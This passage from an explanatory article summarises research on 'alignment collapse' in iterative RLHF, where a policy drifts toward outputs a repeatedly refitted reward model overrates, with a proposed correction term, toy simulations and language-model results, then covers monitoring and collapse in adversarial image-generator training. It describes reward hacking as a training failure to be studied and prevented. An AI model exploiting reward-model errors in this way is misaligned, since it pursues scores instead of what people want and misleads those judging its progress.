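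Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, analyze a related danger in which a policy is trained to raise its current score while the reward model is repeatedly refitted on the policy's outputs. The policy's training doesn't account for how those outputs will change the reward model. The policy moves toward outputs that the reward model overrates, and by the time refitting corrects the error, it may have moved to other overrated outputs. The paper calls it "alignment collapse" when this cycle leads the policy away from what people want.

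Their mathematics is a version of the bilevel formulation in which the policy moves first and the reward model responds. Taking the policy's influence on the refitted reward model into account then amounts to ordinary training on a different reward:

r̃(x) = r(x) + ḡ · I(x)

Here I(x) is the shift in the reward model's weights if refitting gave output x slightly more importance, and ḡ is the average gradient of the score with respect to those weights. Their product, which standard training leaves out, estimates how much x would raise or lower the policy's average score after refitting.

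Computing I(x) exactly is impractical for large models. For a reward model fitted by squared error, Gauthier and colleagues approximate the missing term by

−γ · [r(x) − U(x)] · ‖∇_φ r(x)‖²

where U is the true value, φ the reward model's weights and γ the strength of the correction. The term penalizes overrated outputs and favors underrated ones, most strongly where refitting would change the score most. The exact term is less clearly benign, because it favors any output that would make the refitted reward model more generous on average. The approximation instead compares each output's own score with its true value.

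In a toy case that shows the effect, the policy outputs 50 numbers, of which only the first three are meant to matter to people. The true value peaks at 10 when each of the three equals 2 and falls off quickly on either side. The reward model is linear, so it multiplies each number by a weight and adds the results. Its score keeps rising as the numbers grow, so it can't represent a peak. The weights start near 1 for the first three numbers and near 0 for the rest. A penalty of 0.1 times the sum of the squared numbers discourages large outputs.

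Compare two outputs, with starting weights of exactly 1 and 0, γ = 0.1 and all the other numbers at zero:

| First three numbers | True value | Score minus cost | With the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 2 | 10 | 4.8 | 9.6 |
| 4, 4, 4 | 0.27 | 7.2 | −49 |

Without the correction, the policy is more likely to produce the nearly worthless output. The simulation alternated between training the policy and the reward model for 300 rounds. The standard policy increasingly exploited the 47 irrelevant numbers, and its true value dropped. The corrected policy ended close to the peak. This is expected because the correction used the true value, which nobody has in practice.

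The toy reward model was also unusually weak, since it couldn't represent the true value and learned only from the latest output. In a second simulation, which used a small neural network as the reward model, either enlarging the network or training it on all past outputs instead of the latest 50 largely removed the collapse. Training it on the latest 500 didn't reliably help. Refitting is therefore safer when developers add the new votes to the old ones.

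Gauthier and colleagues also tested a 1-billion-parameter language model, using another language model in place of human voters. The corrected version, which queried the simulated voters when choosing outputs, beat standard refitting in 63% of comparisons judged by a third model, excluding ties. A more practical version, which estimated the reward model's errors from how the reward model changed between successive versions, won 55%. None of these experiments involves images or compares refitting with a frozen reward model.

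### A reward that keeps moving

Updating the reward model during training also makes progress harder to monitor. Scores from different points in training aren't directly comparable, because different versions of the reward model produced them. In an ideal adversarial run, the discriminator's output ends at 0.5 for every image, however much the images have improved. Developers therefore can't use the training score to choose a checkpoint and need human evaluation or held-out metrics from the start.

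The training can also break down. In *FAIL*, the score-only version improved fastest but collapsed after about 450 updates, while the gradient version remained stable for 2,000. This reverses the usual expectation that following a reward's gradient leads to more hacking. Ma and colleagues stabilized the score-only version by ignoring images whose estimated divergence from the reference model was more than two standard deviations above the batch average. It then ran for 800 updates without collapsing, and its UniGenBench score rose slightly, from 64.75 to 65.49.

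The results of joint training also depend on the generator's starting point. Ma and colleagues normally trained the generator to imitate Gemini's images before adversarial training. Without this step, the score-only version could collapse within about 100 updates. The gradient version did not collapse, but its UniGenBench score after 800 updates was only 55.2, compared with 63.4 with the step. Its HPSv3 score was slightly higher without the step, at 11.28 compared with 11.17, so a developer who relied on that metric would have missed the loss of prompt adherence.
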